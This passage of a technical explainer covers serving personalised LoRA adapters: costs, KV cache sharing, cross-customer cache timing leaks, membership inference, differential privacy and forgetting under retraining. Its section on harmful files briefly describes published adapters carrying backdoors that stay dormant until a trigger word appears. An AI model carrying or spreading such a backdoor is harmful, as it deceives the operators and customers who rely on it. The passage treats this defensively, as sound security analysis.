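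The traffic was less varied than these figures suggest. The recorded requests went to only 5 adapters, which Jaiswal and colleagues artificially split into 50, 100 or 200. Most tests used four servers. The researchers attribute their system's lead over Toppings to Toppings ignoring adapter rank, but Toppings' published scheduler does account for rank, so that comparison is less reliable than the one with S-LoRA.

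Their data on how companies use adapters may be more valuable than the speed-ups. In a week of October 2025, the company had more than a thousand adapters in service, and for one base model in one region, the five most popular adapters received over 70% of the requests. Adapters that popular have enough traffic to justify merging and dedicated servers. Most of the others received well under 1% each and are affordable to serve only with batching.

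### What vLLM and SGLang support

Operators no longer have to write this themselves. In both vLLM and SGLang, each request specifies an adapter, and the server can process it alongside requests for the base model or other adapters. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes how a running server can load adapters from a local folder or, with a plugin, from cloud storage, and replace an adapter with a newer version under the same name. It also warns against enabling run-time loading in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. NVIDIA offers similar loading in Dynamo, its software for serving models across many machines. If an operator uses vLLM with separate machines for prefill and decode, both kinds must have the adapter.

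By default, SGLang allows eight adapters in a batch. When the adapter slots on the GPU are full, it removes the adapter that has gone unused the longest. An operator can pin a busy firm's adapter to keep it loaded, but at least one slot must stay unpinned, or requests for all other adapters would wait forever. Popular adapters can also hold every slot if their requests keep coming. If the operator sets an optional time limit, SGLang stops giving new requests to one of these adapters once the limit passes, to make room for the waiting one.

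Eight is a low limit for an email service in which almost every request needs a different adapter. The company could raise it to 32, but that would use more GPU memory. The 32 places take 2.7 gigabytes at rank 16. If the server sizes every place for a maximum rank of 256, they take 43 gigabytes, more than half the memory of a large A100, even if every adapter is small. For this reason, vLLM advises operators to set the maximum no higher than the rank of their largest adapter.

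Serving programs do not adopt all published methods quickly. SGLang credits both Punica and S-LoRA, but its mid-2026 documentation still listed S-LoRA's shared paging as under development.

### Why adapters cannot share a key-value cache

Adapters interfere with prefix caching, another way of saving work. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a firm's standing instructions. After the base model has processed that text once, the server can keep the resulting keys and values and reuse them for every later request that starts the same way, which skips most of the prefill stage.

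The saved numbers depend on the adapter. If $x^{(l)}$ is the input that a token brings to layer l, its key under adapter u is

$$k^{(l)}=x^{(l)}\left(W_K^{(l)}+A_u^{(l)}B_u^{(l)}\right),$$

and its value has the same form. Another person's adapter has a different A and B, so it gives different keys. Leaving the key and value matrices alone doesn't solve the problem, because $x^{(l)}$ is the output of the layers below, which the adapter has also changed. In that case only the first layer's keys and values would be the same for everyone. If the server reused a colleague's cache anyway, the model would combine two people's adapters in a way that neither adapter's training had covered.

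Suppose the email company puts the same 1,000 tokens of instructions before every request. With the base model, all ten thousand employees can share one 131-megabyte cache, but with personal adapters each employee needs her own, which takes 1.3 terabytes in total. SGLang's *Radix Cache Eviction Policies* explains that when the cache is full, the server by default discards the cached text that has gone unused the longest. If an employee writes only three emails a day, her cached instructions will almost always be gone by the next one, and the server will have to process them again.

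Reusing a cache under a single adapter is easier, and serving software has begun to support it. In June 2025, the example commands in SGLang's *LoRA Serving* turned off prefix caching whenever they used an adapter, but the current examples do not. Documentation for an earlier version of NVIDIA's Dynamo lists support for routing adapter requests to machines that already hold a useful cache. This helps a firm whose staff share one adapter and use it all day.

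The formula also suggests two ways an operator could reuse some of the cache across adapters. The first is to have the adapter change only the upper 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. The lower 16 then produce the same keys and values for everyone, so the server can share half the cache, but the adapter has fewer matrices to change. The second is to process the shared instructions with the base model alone and switch the adapter on only from the employee's own request onwards. All employees can then use the same cache for the instructions, but the adapter can no longer affect how the model processes them. The adapter also has to be trained under this arrangement, or the keys will be unlike any it was trained on.

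The server could also store the keys in two parts. It would keep one shared copy of the large part, $x^{(l)}W_K^{(l)}$, and store only the 16 numbers of $x^{(l)}A_u^{(l)}$ for each person, instead of 1,024. Above the first layer this is an approximation, because $x^{(l)}$ differs from one adapter to another. The error would depend on how strongly the adapters change the model, which a rank limit doesn't restrict, as the earlier examples showed.

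### Storing a million adapters

At 84 megabytes each, a million rank-16 adapters take 84 terabytes. A million full copies of the model would take about 16 petabytes, roughly 190 times as much. At an assumed storage price of two cents per gigabyte per month, the adapters cost about $1,700 a month in total, or less than a fifth of a cent each, and the full copies cost about $320,000.

Larger models need larger adapters. Jaiswal and colleagues assume a model with 200 billion parameters at one byte each and an adapter 1% of its size. Each adapter takes 2 gigabytes, and five hundred take a terabyte. A million would take 2 petabytes, but storing them would cost only four cents per person per month at the same assumed price.

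Disk space is therefore a small part of the cost, but fast memory is much scarcer. Jaiswal and colleagues considered keeping every adapter on each server's solid-state drive and rejected the idea because reading from the drive took too long. Their system, LoRAServe, instead fetches adapters from other servers' main memory.

### When training pays for itself

An adapter can save money if it replaces part of the prompt. Suppose the base model needs L tokens of instructions and old emails before every request to write in the employee's style, and the adapter makes them unnecessary. If an input token costs p, each request saves L × p. Training costs C once, so the adapter has paid for itself after

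$$N=\frac{C}{L\,p}$$

requests. The prices in this formula change often. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, says that more efficient software, including special kernels for LoRA, has allowed it to cut what it charges for Tinker.

This example assumes round prices of $2 per million tokens for training and $0.20 per million for input. Three training passes over the employee's 300,000 tokens of old email use 900,000 tokens, so C is $1.80. If the adapter replaces 1,000 prompt tokens, each request saves $0.0002 and N is 9,000. At three emails a day, she needs more than eight years to break even. A firm with a thousand employees might train one adapter on ten times as much text for $18. It needs 90,000 requests to break even, and its staff reach that in a month because they send 3,000 a day.

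Cached prompts push the break-even point further away, because the tokens that the adapter replaces were cheaper to begin with. If a share h of them comes from the cache at a fraction c of the full price, then

$$N=\frac{C}{L\,p\,(1-h+ch)}.$$

If every token is cached at a tenth of the price, N is ten times as large and the firm needs 300 days. The discount applies mainly to fixed instructions, since emails newly retrieved for each request are rarely in the cache.

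An adapter can also make the rest of the prompt more expensive. Suppose 800 tokens of common rules stay in the prompt. The base model read them from a shared cache at a tenth of the full price, but the employee's adapter has to process them at full price. That adds the cost of 720 tokens to each request and reduces the saving from 1,000 tokens to 280, so her break-even point rises from 9,000 requests to about 32,000. With more than about 1,100 tokens of common rules, the adapter would never pay for itself.

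Retraining imposes a deadline. If the company retrains an adapter every T days and its owner makes n requests a day, the adapter saves money only if

$$nT>\frac{C}{L\,p}.$$

The firm in the example makes 90,000 requests a month, so monthly retraining would exactly cancel the savings. The employee makes 90 requests a month and needs 9,000 to break even.

Hourly hosting fees, such as those Microsoft charges for each deployed model, matter even more. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, a model costs $36 a day to host. The firm's shorter prompts save 60 cents a day, so it would need 180,000 requests a day to cover the fee, before training costs. For smaller customers, an adapter can save money only on a service that runs many adapters on shared GPUs and charges by use.

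Shorter prompts also reduce the wait for the first token and free GPU memory, benefits that the formula leaves out. The key-value cache for a thousand tokens takes 131 megabytes, while the adapter that replaces those tokens takes 84 megabytes.

### A thousand firms or a million people

A provider serving a million people could train one adapter for each person, or one for each of a thousand firms with a thousand employees. Either way, three email drafts per person per day come to three million requests. If each draft has 150 tokens and all the work falls within eight hours, the provider must generate about 15,600 tokens per second. At the speed Punica reached with a 7-billion-parameter model, that takes 15 A100 GPUs, assuming demand is even across the eight hours.

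The total compute for training depends heavily on the number of adapters. Training takes about four arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 29 quadrillion for the employee's 900,000 training tokens. If an A100 runs at 40% of its peak speed, training her adapter takes just under four minutes, and training the firm's takes ten times as long.

| | One adapter per firm | One adapter per person |
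|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Storage | 84 GB | 84 TB |
| Requests per adapter per day | 3,000 | 3 |
| GPUs for serving | 15 | 15 |
| GPUs for retraining every month | 1 | 89 |
| Training at $2 per million tokens | $18,000 | $1.8 million |
| Time to break even, without caching | 30 days | 3,000 days |

The firms' adapters are also easy to keep in GPU memory. If the scheduler assigns 67 firms to each GPU, their adapters take up 5.6 gigabytes and can stay there permanently, with no loading delays. Fifteen machines with 900 gigabytes of main memory each could hold only about a sixth of the people's adapters, so most requests would have to wait for an adapter to load from disk or from another machine. Across the service, about a hundred people a second would request adapters that aren't in GPU memory.

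A lower rank would reduce storage. A rank-1 adapter has more than enough weights for one person's mail, by Thinking Machines' rough rule, and a million of them take 5.2 terabytes, which would fit on the fifteen machines. But training them would take nearly as long as training higher-rank adapters, because most of the arithmetic involves the frozen weights. Hypernetworks such as Profile-to-PEFT generate each user's adapter instead of training it. At the 0.57 seconds per user that Tan and colleagues measured, one GPU could generate a million adapters in about a week, compared with more than seven years to train them separately.

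An adapter for a lightly active user is unlikely to save the provider money. But $1.80 is little compared with what many people pay for software, and a customer who notices better drafts could easily pay enough to cover it.

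## Keeping customers' data and adapters apart

When the email company trains an adapter for one firm, it doesn't change any weights that other firms use. Processing different firms' requests in the same batch doesn't mix their data either, because the server computes each output from that request's own tokens and the adapter chosen for it. If a firm cancels and the company deletes the firm's unmerged adapter, the base model is exactly as it was before the adapter was trained.

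This holds only for adapters trained separately, not for methods such as MTA that build one person's adapter from other people's. PRISP uses neither other users' adapters nor their data, and Park and colleagues describe it as free of privacy problems by design. But this design only keeps other users' data out of an adapter. The employee's adapter may still reveal her own mail to anyone else who can use it.

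Keeping customers apart also doesn't hide their data from the provider. Tan and colleagues suggest that people who care most about privacy should use an adapter without retrieval, since retrieval sends parts of their history to a central model. Avoiding retrieval protects the employee only if she trains and runs the adapter herself. The email company does both on its own servers, so it sees her mail with or without retrieval.

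### Sending each request to the right adapter

A server with thousands of adapters has to pick one for every request. If it picks the wrong one, an employee's draft may be written in another firm's style, perhaps with that firm's product names or prices. This could happen through a software bug or because two files have the same name. The server might also accept any adapter name in a request without checking that the sender is allowed to use it.

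Nobody seems to have published how often providers misroute drafts. At an error rate of one in a million, a provider that handles three million drafts a day would misroute three of them daily.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a service that runs inside protected hardware and ties the adapter its owner approved to the one the server runs, but only for a single fixed adapter. For several owners, it proposes that each request's authorization cover the adapter's identity, what the client may call and what the owner allows. It also suggests checking the routing and the contents of memory by alternating between owners' adapters, but leaves this to future work. A simpler safeguard is for the server to choose the adapter from the sender's authenticated account and ignore any adapter name in the request. This takes one lookup, but it wouldn't catch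 a wrong file stored under the right name.

### Caches that customers share

A model returns its first token faster when the beginning of the prompt is already in the prefix cache. If customers share a cache, one customer can tell from the response time that another recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They compared how long providers took to respond to new prompts of random letters and to prompts whose first 95% another account had already sent. They found caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, customers in different organizations shared a cache. An OpenAI embedding model shared its cache across organizations, while GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within an organization. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers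 made changes.

About a year later, Fahey ran a similar test in *CacheProbe* (2026) on one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Fahey found no sharing between accounts that used the providers directly, but found it at all three when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' requests under its own account. At Groq, the reported token counts showed a 100% hit rate between customers, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. Fireworks reported no counts, but its average wait fell from 428 to 386 milliseconds when another customer had already sent a request with the same beginning. The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own credentials for each provider.

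The email company would be in OpenRouter's position if it served several hundred firms through one account with a model provider. The provider would treat the firms as a single organization, so they could share a cache even though the provider had kept its promise not to share caches between organizations.

Separate adapters reduce this leak because each one already needs its own cache. The leak remains for requests to the base model and among people who share an adapter. It would also return if, to share more of the cache, the company adapted only the upper layers or processed common instructions with the base model alone.

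The most direct remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes a way to do this with a salt, a customer-specific value that the server mixes into the labels of cached text so that identical text from two customers doesn't match. Salting doesn't work for caches that match similar prompts instead of identical ones.

*Mirage* (2026) points out that full separation loses the savings from sharing common text. For 300 firms with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions, Llama 3.1 8B would need about 39 gigabytes of cache instead of 131 megabytes. Separating only sensitive text keeps more of these savings, but everyone who uses that text for innocent reasons still has to wait while the server processes it again. The risk varies between prompts, since *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the timing difference grows with the size of the model and the length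 of the reused text.

### Finding out what an adapter was trained on

The employee's adapter has room to memorize all her mail, but that doesn't establish how much of it another person could recover. Researchers test this in two main ways. Extraction tests check whether the model's output contains training text. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. For a firm's adapter, that could confirm that a leaked email is genuine or that a certain client was involved in a dispute.

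Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. They look only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Training on a text usually makes its correct tokens more likely, even when another token remains the model's first choice. If $\delta_t$ is the change in the log-probability of the correct token at position t, and E is the set of positions where the model's first choice is wrong, the score is

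$$\text{EZ}(x)=\frac{\sum_{t\in E}\max(\delta_t,0)}{\sum_{t\in E}\max(-\delta_t,0)}.$$

A high score means that fine-tuning mostly raised these probabilities, which suggests that the text was in the training data.

They tested three models on news articles with both full fine-tuning and rank-16 LoRA. The table gives the share of training texts that the test identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of other texts. Random guessing would identify 1%.

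| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA leaked far less at every model size, but larger models leaked more. Leakage also depended on the data, since the same test identified 46.7% of the training texts for a Llama 2 adapter trained on another news collection. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA setting, so the table doesn't show how rank affects leakage. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorization rises with rank and then levels off.

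Even identifying 17.6% of the training emails may be of limited use to an attacker. If the attacker had 10,000 possible emails, of which 100 were in the training data, the test would correctly identify about 18 and wrongly flag 99. It would be more useful to someone who already had good reason to suspect that a particular email was in the training data.

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested how well an attacker with the adapter file and the base model could identify texts used in training. Anyone could have this access if the owner published the adapter. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a text the model never trained on, so 0.5 means guessing. After three passes through 8,000 medical exam questions, the best of their 15 tests reached 0.775 on Llama 2, compared with 0.689 when the attacker didn't use the base model for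 comparison. More passes can weaken privacy further, and after ten the best AUC could approach 1.

The AUC also depended on which layers had adapters. On a news dataset, it was 0.765 with adapters on all the matrices in Llama 2 and 0.597 with adapters on only the query, key and value matrices, even though Ran and colleagues raised the rank to make up for using fewer matrices. Thinking Machines had found that attention-only adapters learn less well, so an operator may have to give up some quality for this protection.

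Of the defences that Ran and colleagues tried, only dropout and leaving out certain layers reduced the risk without much loss of quality. Dropout randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step. At a rate of 95%, it lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154, added negligible computation and kept performance fairly stable. At 99%, performance also fell.

LoRA models also leaked less training text in extraction tests. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, trained GPT-2 models on scientific papers and generated 1,000 samples from each. When every training text appeared 20 times, a plagiarism detector found paraphrased training text in over 50% of the samples from the fully fine-tuned model, but in almost none from the LoRA model. The models generated these samples without a prompt, so the test doesn't show what they would write if someone supplied the first half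 of a confidential document.

LoRA can reduce the leakage of training data without eliminating it. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) studied models that several parties trained together on medical text without pooling their data. LoRA reduced memorization by up to a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, but even the lowest memorization score after fine-tuning was more than ten times the score before fine-tuning.

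The company could remove names and account numbers from the mail before training. This helps, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites work in which attackers reconstructed removed details from the surrounding text with high accuracy. These tests matter more for a firm's adapter that a thousand people use, or for any adapter file that leaves the company, than for an adapter that only the employee can use, since she already has her own mail.

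### What private training costs in quality

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what a trained model can reveal about any single record. During training, the software caps each record's influence on an update and adds random noise. If M is the training procedure, and D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, then for every set S of possible trained models

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

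A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ allows for a small probability of exceeding the limit.

Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, measured how much differential privacy at ε ≈ 8 reduces the gains from training. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA, and LoRA with differential privacy to train a small Qwen3 model to imitate a larger one that could see the reference answers. The table shows the improvement over the untrained model in percentage points, followed by the share of training records that their membership test identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

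| Training method | Mathematics | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +5.00; 41.8% | +3.98; 74.0% | +0.57; 43.4% |
| LoRA | +2.50; 9.8% | +2.46; 26.8% | +0.14; 14.6% |
| LoRA with differential privacy | +1.67; 1.4% | +0.04; 2.3% | +0.07; 2.7% |

With differential privacy, the test did little better than guessing, but in medicine nearly all the benefit of training was lost too. The mathematics result looks better but is less certain than it seems, because the benchmark has only 30 problems with eight attempts at each, and the two LoRA gains differ by two correct attempts out of 240. The programming gains are too small to judge how much of the benefit differential privacy removes. LoRA improved the model less than full fine-tuning did in all three subjects, so some of its privacy advantage may come from learning less.

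The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is weak, because adding one record could make some outcomes almost 3,000 ($e^8$) times as likely. The low detection rates show that this particular attack failed, but a better one might succeed.

The guarantee also covers one record at a time, here one email, and it weakens as the same information appears in more records. If the employee has quoted a confidential price in 200 emails, protecting each email separately does very little to hide the price. Private training could still learn her style for the same reason, because it appears in almost everything she writes. To protect everything about one person in a firm's adapter, the company would have to cap the combined influence of all her emails, which would require more noise for the same ε.

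### Copied adapters and harmful files

An adapter can be valuable, so a customer may want to stop others from copying it. *VeilTune* (2026) studied cases in which one party owns the adapter and another owns the training data. Existing protocols for this kind of training hide much of the computation but reveal some intermediate results to the data owner. In tests with RoBERTa-large, a small language model, the data owner could use those results to build a copy of the adapter under every protocol tested.

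On three text-classification tasks, the copies gave the same answer as the original on at least 93.9% of test inputs. A local model used for comparison agreed with the original on up to 92.2%, so the leak may have improved some copies only slightly. The evidence is clearer on the hardest task, where agreement was 82.9–93.0% for the copies and at most 72.4% for the local model. Results from a single training step were enough to make a copy, so *VeilTune* concludes that a secure protocol must hide every value that depends on the adapter throughout training.

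The email company's customers see only finished drafts, but they could collect many of them and train a model to imitate the adapter. The company could limit each customer's requests, but this would inconvenience heavy users. It also wouldn't protect a firm's writing style very well, because everyone who receives the firm's email has examples of that style.

Harmful adapters are a risk when customers can bring their own. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who publish adapters with backdoors, which make the model behave normally until a certain word or topic appears. Anyone who downloads such an adapter and runs or merges it may get the hidden behaviour. On a shared server, an unmerged adapter changes only the outputs of requests that use it, so a firm that installs a harmful one mainly endangers itself, but if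 the operator merges that adapter into the shared model, every customer gets the backdoor.

An adapter file can be more dangerous to other customers than the weights inside it. Model files in some older formats can run code when a program opens them, and that code could reach whatever else is on the machine. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, avoid this problem. The operator can also refuse adapters that it didn't train, but then customers can't bring adapters from elsewhere. How often harmful adapters reach shared servers is unknown.

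A customer who trains an adapter also has to trust the files that training starts from. *MineGrad* (2026) shows that someone who tampers with the base model or the LoRA modules before training can recover sensitive training data. Using a base model from its original publisher and checking that the file is unchanged reduces this risk, unless the publisher is the attacker.

### Confidential documents inside one firm

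A firm's employees don't all have the same access to its documents. If the firm trains one adapter on client correspondence, personnel files and board papers, everyone who uses the adapter may be able to see information from all three. A salary or a planned redundancy could appear in an ordinary draft without anyone attacking the adapter. Keeping firms' adapters separate doesn't prevent this, since every request comes from the right firm and goes to the right adapter.

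Retrieval handles permissions much better than adapters do. Each time an employee sends a request, the search program can check which documents she may read and leave the rest out of the prompt. If a document becomes confidential, the firm changes its access list and the next search uses the new list. An adapter has no record of which document influenced which weight, so the firm would have to retrain it without that document.

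The firm could train separate adapters for different levels of access. If there are three levels and each includes everything below it, three adapters are enough. But access levels often don't nest this way. With four restricted collections and employees who may have access to any combination of them, the firm could need 16 adapters. At the earlier example price of $18 each, all 16 would cost only $288 to train. The larger problem is that each adapter gets less use. If 3,000 requests a day divide evenly among the 16, an adapter that needs 90,000 requests to pay for itself takes 480 days, instead of the 30 it would take if it handled every request.

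Training one adapter for each collection would require only four adapters. The server could then add together the corrections from the adapters that an employee is allowed to use. However, the adapters would run in combinations not covered in training, so the firm would have to test whether each combination works.

Caches raise a smaller version of the same problem. Gu and colleagues note that sharing a cache within an organization carries a slight risk when some members, such as a chief executive, use confidential information in their prompts. Separate caches for each access level would prevent this, but fewer prompts could then reuse cached work.

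For the email company's customers, it is safest to train the adapter only on documents that everyone who uses it may read, and to use retrieval for restricted ones. This should reduce quality only slightly if the adapter is mainly for style, because ordinary client correspondence shows how the firm writes.

### What providers promise

Thinking Machines Lab promises that customers own all their content on Tinker and that the company never trains on it. Organizations can divide their work into projects and limit access to data and training to each project's members. Administrators can assign permissions by role and read an activity log. The company also offers encryption and private network connections.

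Customers can check some of these promises more easily than others:

| Promise | Evidence beyond the provider's word |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks keep different accounts' caches apart | Fahey found no sharing with direct access in late 2025, for one model from each |
| Amazon gives each customer a private copy of the model | No outside test |
| Thinking Machines Lab doesn't train on customer content | No outside test |
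| Thinking Machines Lab limits access by project and role | No outside test, but a customer can try it with its own accounts |
| Thinking Machines Lab encrypts customer data | No outside test |

Ilić and colleagues point out that membership inference tests, which check whether a model was trained on particular data, often fail on large pretrained models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text only a few times. If a customer tested a provider's next model and found nothing, that would be weak evidence that the provider hadn't trained on its data.

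Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to run the model. Hiding them from the server's operator while the model runs requires protected hardware of the kind described in the Intel TDX paper.

### What deletion leaves behind

When a firm cancels and the email company deletes the firm's adapter, the trained correction is gone from the running service, but other copies of the same information may remain. The training file still contains the original emails, logs may contain prompts and drafts, and backups may hold the adapter and versions saved during training. The email company should set a deletion date for each of these places and tell the customer how long backups last. It can't delete any copies of the adapter that the firm's employees downloaded.

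The adapter may also have influenced other models. If the company used MTA and chose the employee as an anchor, other people's adapters contain part of hers. A hypernetwork trained on her history would also retain what it learned from her data after her own adapter was deleted. In both cases, removing her data's influence completely requires retraining those models without it.

Models trained on the adapter's outputs are harder to trace. The closest evidence that they can reveal the original data comes from Lu and colleagues. In their experiments, only the teacher had the confidential reference answers, which were in its prompt, and the student learned from the teacher's predictions. Their membership test still reached an average AUC of 0.875 over 15 student models, and about 0.75 when it used only the students' text and not their token probabilities. An adapter holds the data in its weights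 rather than its prompt, so the leakage could differ. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a second model can't reveal the original emails just because it never read them.

Adapters make it faster to remove a single email. The company can delete it from the training file and train a new adapter on the rest, which takes about four minutes for the employee's adapter and 40 for the firm's in the earlier example. With full fine-tuning, it would have to retrain the whole model.

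## Keeping an adapter current

An adapter can go out of date because its owner changes, for example when an employee moves to another department or her firm renames its products. It can also stop working because the provider replaces its base model.

### When the user changes

*SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) measured how much people's writing changes by splitting each researcher's abstracts and each product reviewer's reviews into five consecutive periods. Between the first and last periods, the meaning of the abstracts shifted 7.1 times as much as it varied at random within one person's work, and the meaning of the reviews shifted 4.1 times as much. Style, measured from function words such as "the" and "of", shifted 2.8 times as much as the random baseline in abstracts and 4.3 times in reviews. Kim and Kim don't claim that every shift is a change in preference. A researcher who takes up a new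 subject writes different abstracts but may want the same things from an assistant.

Suppose the email company updates the employee's adapter every month, when she has sent 90 new emails. Its options differ in what it has to store and what it may lose:

| Method | What the company keeps | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | All her mail | Nothing through age, but 2,000 old emails outweigh 90 new ones |
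| Continue training the same adapter | The latest adapter | Old habits that the new mail doesn't repeat |
| Continue, with replay | The latest adapter and a sample of old mail | Habits missing from the sample |
| Add a new adapter each month | Every adapter | Old behaviour that the new corrections disturb |
| Merge each new adapter into the old one | One merged adapter | Whatever the merge overwrites |

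At the earlier example price, retraining on everything costs $1.88 the first month, compared with 8 cents for training on only the new mail. Adding adapters moves the cost to serving. The server sums their corrections, and

$$B_1A_1x+B_2A_2x=\begin{pmatrix}B_1 & B_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\ A_2\end{pmatrix}x,$$

so two rank-16 adapters amount to one adapter of rank 32. After a year she would have a rank-192 adapter that takes up a gigabyte.

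Kim and Kim tested several of these options with rank-8 adapters on a 4-billion-parameter model, using 100 users per task. The table gives ROUGE-1 for abstracts. Each score covers the last tenth of that period, which the adapter had not trained on.

| Method | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.300 | 0.298 |
| New adapter, trained on that period only | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.318 |
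| One adapter, trained further each period | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.292 | 0.282 |
| The same, with a penalty on changing important weights | 0.337 | 0.335 | 0.328 | 0.323 |
| The same, with new updates orthogonal to old ones | 0.334 | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.299 |
| The same, with replay of selected old examples | 0.336 | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

The adapter that kept training ended up worse than no adapter. Too much training seems a likely cause, since updating on a random 30% of each period's data raised the average score from 0.300 to 0.312. Forgetting old preferences doesn't explain the result, because every test used the user's current writing. The same procedure did little harm on product reviews, where the score went from 0.310 to 0.306 but stayed above the 0.303 of the model without an adapter.

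Choosing the 30% more carefully raised the average for abstracts to 0.324. For a request q and the user's response a, the selection score is

$$S(q,a)=-\log\frac{p_{\text{adapted}}(a\mid q)}{p_{\text{base}}(a\mid q)}+\alpha\log p_{\text{base}}(a\mid q).$$

The first term is high when the current adapter predicts the response worse than the base model does, which suggests that the user has a new habit. The second filters out text to which the base model assigns low probability, such as garbled messages. The complete system, SPRInG, also stores up to 50 examples per user that the adapter still predicts badly, and retrieves at most two relevant ones for each request. SPRInG averaged 0.350, and most of its gain over the selectively trained adapter came from retrieval.

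### How much repeated training forgets

To measure forgetting, researchers train a model on several tasks in turn and then retest it on the earlier ones. *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) ran this test on three families of language models with nine task orders, and the methods always ranked the same. Training one adapter on each task in turn caused the most forgetting. Adding separate adapters reduced it, and keeping their updates orthogonal reduced it further. Continual merging into a single adapter caused the least forgetting of the existing methods. The paper's own method reduced forgetting by 31–70% compared with merging.

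Separate adapters can still cause forgetting because the server adds their corrections together. The old weights don't change, but the new ones also affect the output for old requests. Orthogonal updates did well here but poorly in Kim and Kim's test. This may be because distinct tasks can use separate directions, while one person's new abstracts require many of the same directions as her old ones.

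The amount of forgetting varies widely between experiments. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a small BERT model on a series of classification tasks. Full fine-tuning lost 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks, while LoRA lost only 0.6. But LoRA finished with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, so it had learned less to begin with.

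Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, found far larger drops in performance. They taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. The model's score on unrelated factual questions then fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA.

These results don't contradict each other, because the BERT experiment tested earlier fine-tuning tasks, while Lin and colleagues tested knowledge from pretraining. Training on one fact per step is also unusually harsh. Updating an email assistant after every message would be similar, so the company has a good reason to collect a month's mail first. With an adapter, the lost knowledge is still in the base model, and the company can recover it by switching the adapter off.

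### Training methods that forget less

Common remedies for forgetting have practical costs. As *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, replay may need data that is no longer available, penalties on weight changes can add storage and computation, and other methods need separate parts for each task. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) changes what the model learns from. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains a request x and an expert's answer c, and the student's prompt contains only the request. The student writes a response y, and training reduces

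$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,c)}\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities and $\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)$ the teacher's. (In practice, the same divergence taken in the opposite direction worked better.) The student learns from corrections to its own text and doesn't have to copy an expert's wording, so the model needs to change less. On a tool-use task, the teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained directly on the expert answers.

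The tool-use scores that Thinking Machines Lab published for SDFT match those in this paper, which also measured how each method affected the model's earlier abilities. The table shows the model's average score on six general benchmarks after training on one new skill. The average before training was 65.5.

| New skill | After ordinary fine-tuning | After SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 53.4 | 64.5 |
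| Tool use | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The instruction-following score fell the most. Ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry lowered it from 74.3 to 35.3, while SDFT lowered it only to 66.8. A drop to 35.3 could make an email assistant ignore its firm's rule about delivery dates. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on all three skills in sequence, SDFT preserved earlier skills as the model learned new ones, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't.

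SDFT uses about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, and a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments changed all the weights, so they can't show how well SDFT works with adapters.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)* reports an experiment with rank-64 adapters on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The adapter learned tool use and then science. The paper's percentages imply that the tool-use test had 97 questions and that the model answered 60 correctly before any training.

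| Method | Learning rate | Correct after tool-use training | Correct after science training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0001 | 8 | 63 |
| Ordinary | 0.0005 | 65 | 66 |
| Ordinary | 0.001 | 67 | 8 |
| SDFT | 0.0001 | 62 | 60 |
| SDFT | 0.0005 | 64 | 60 |
| SDFT | 0.001 | 65 | 34 |

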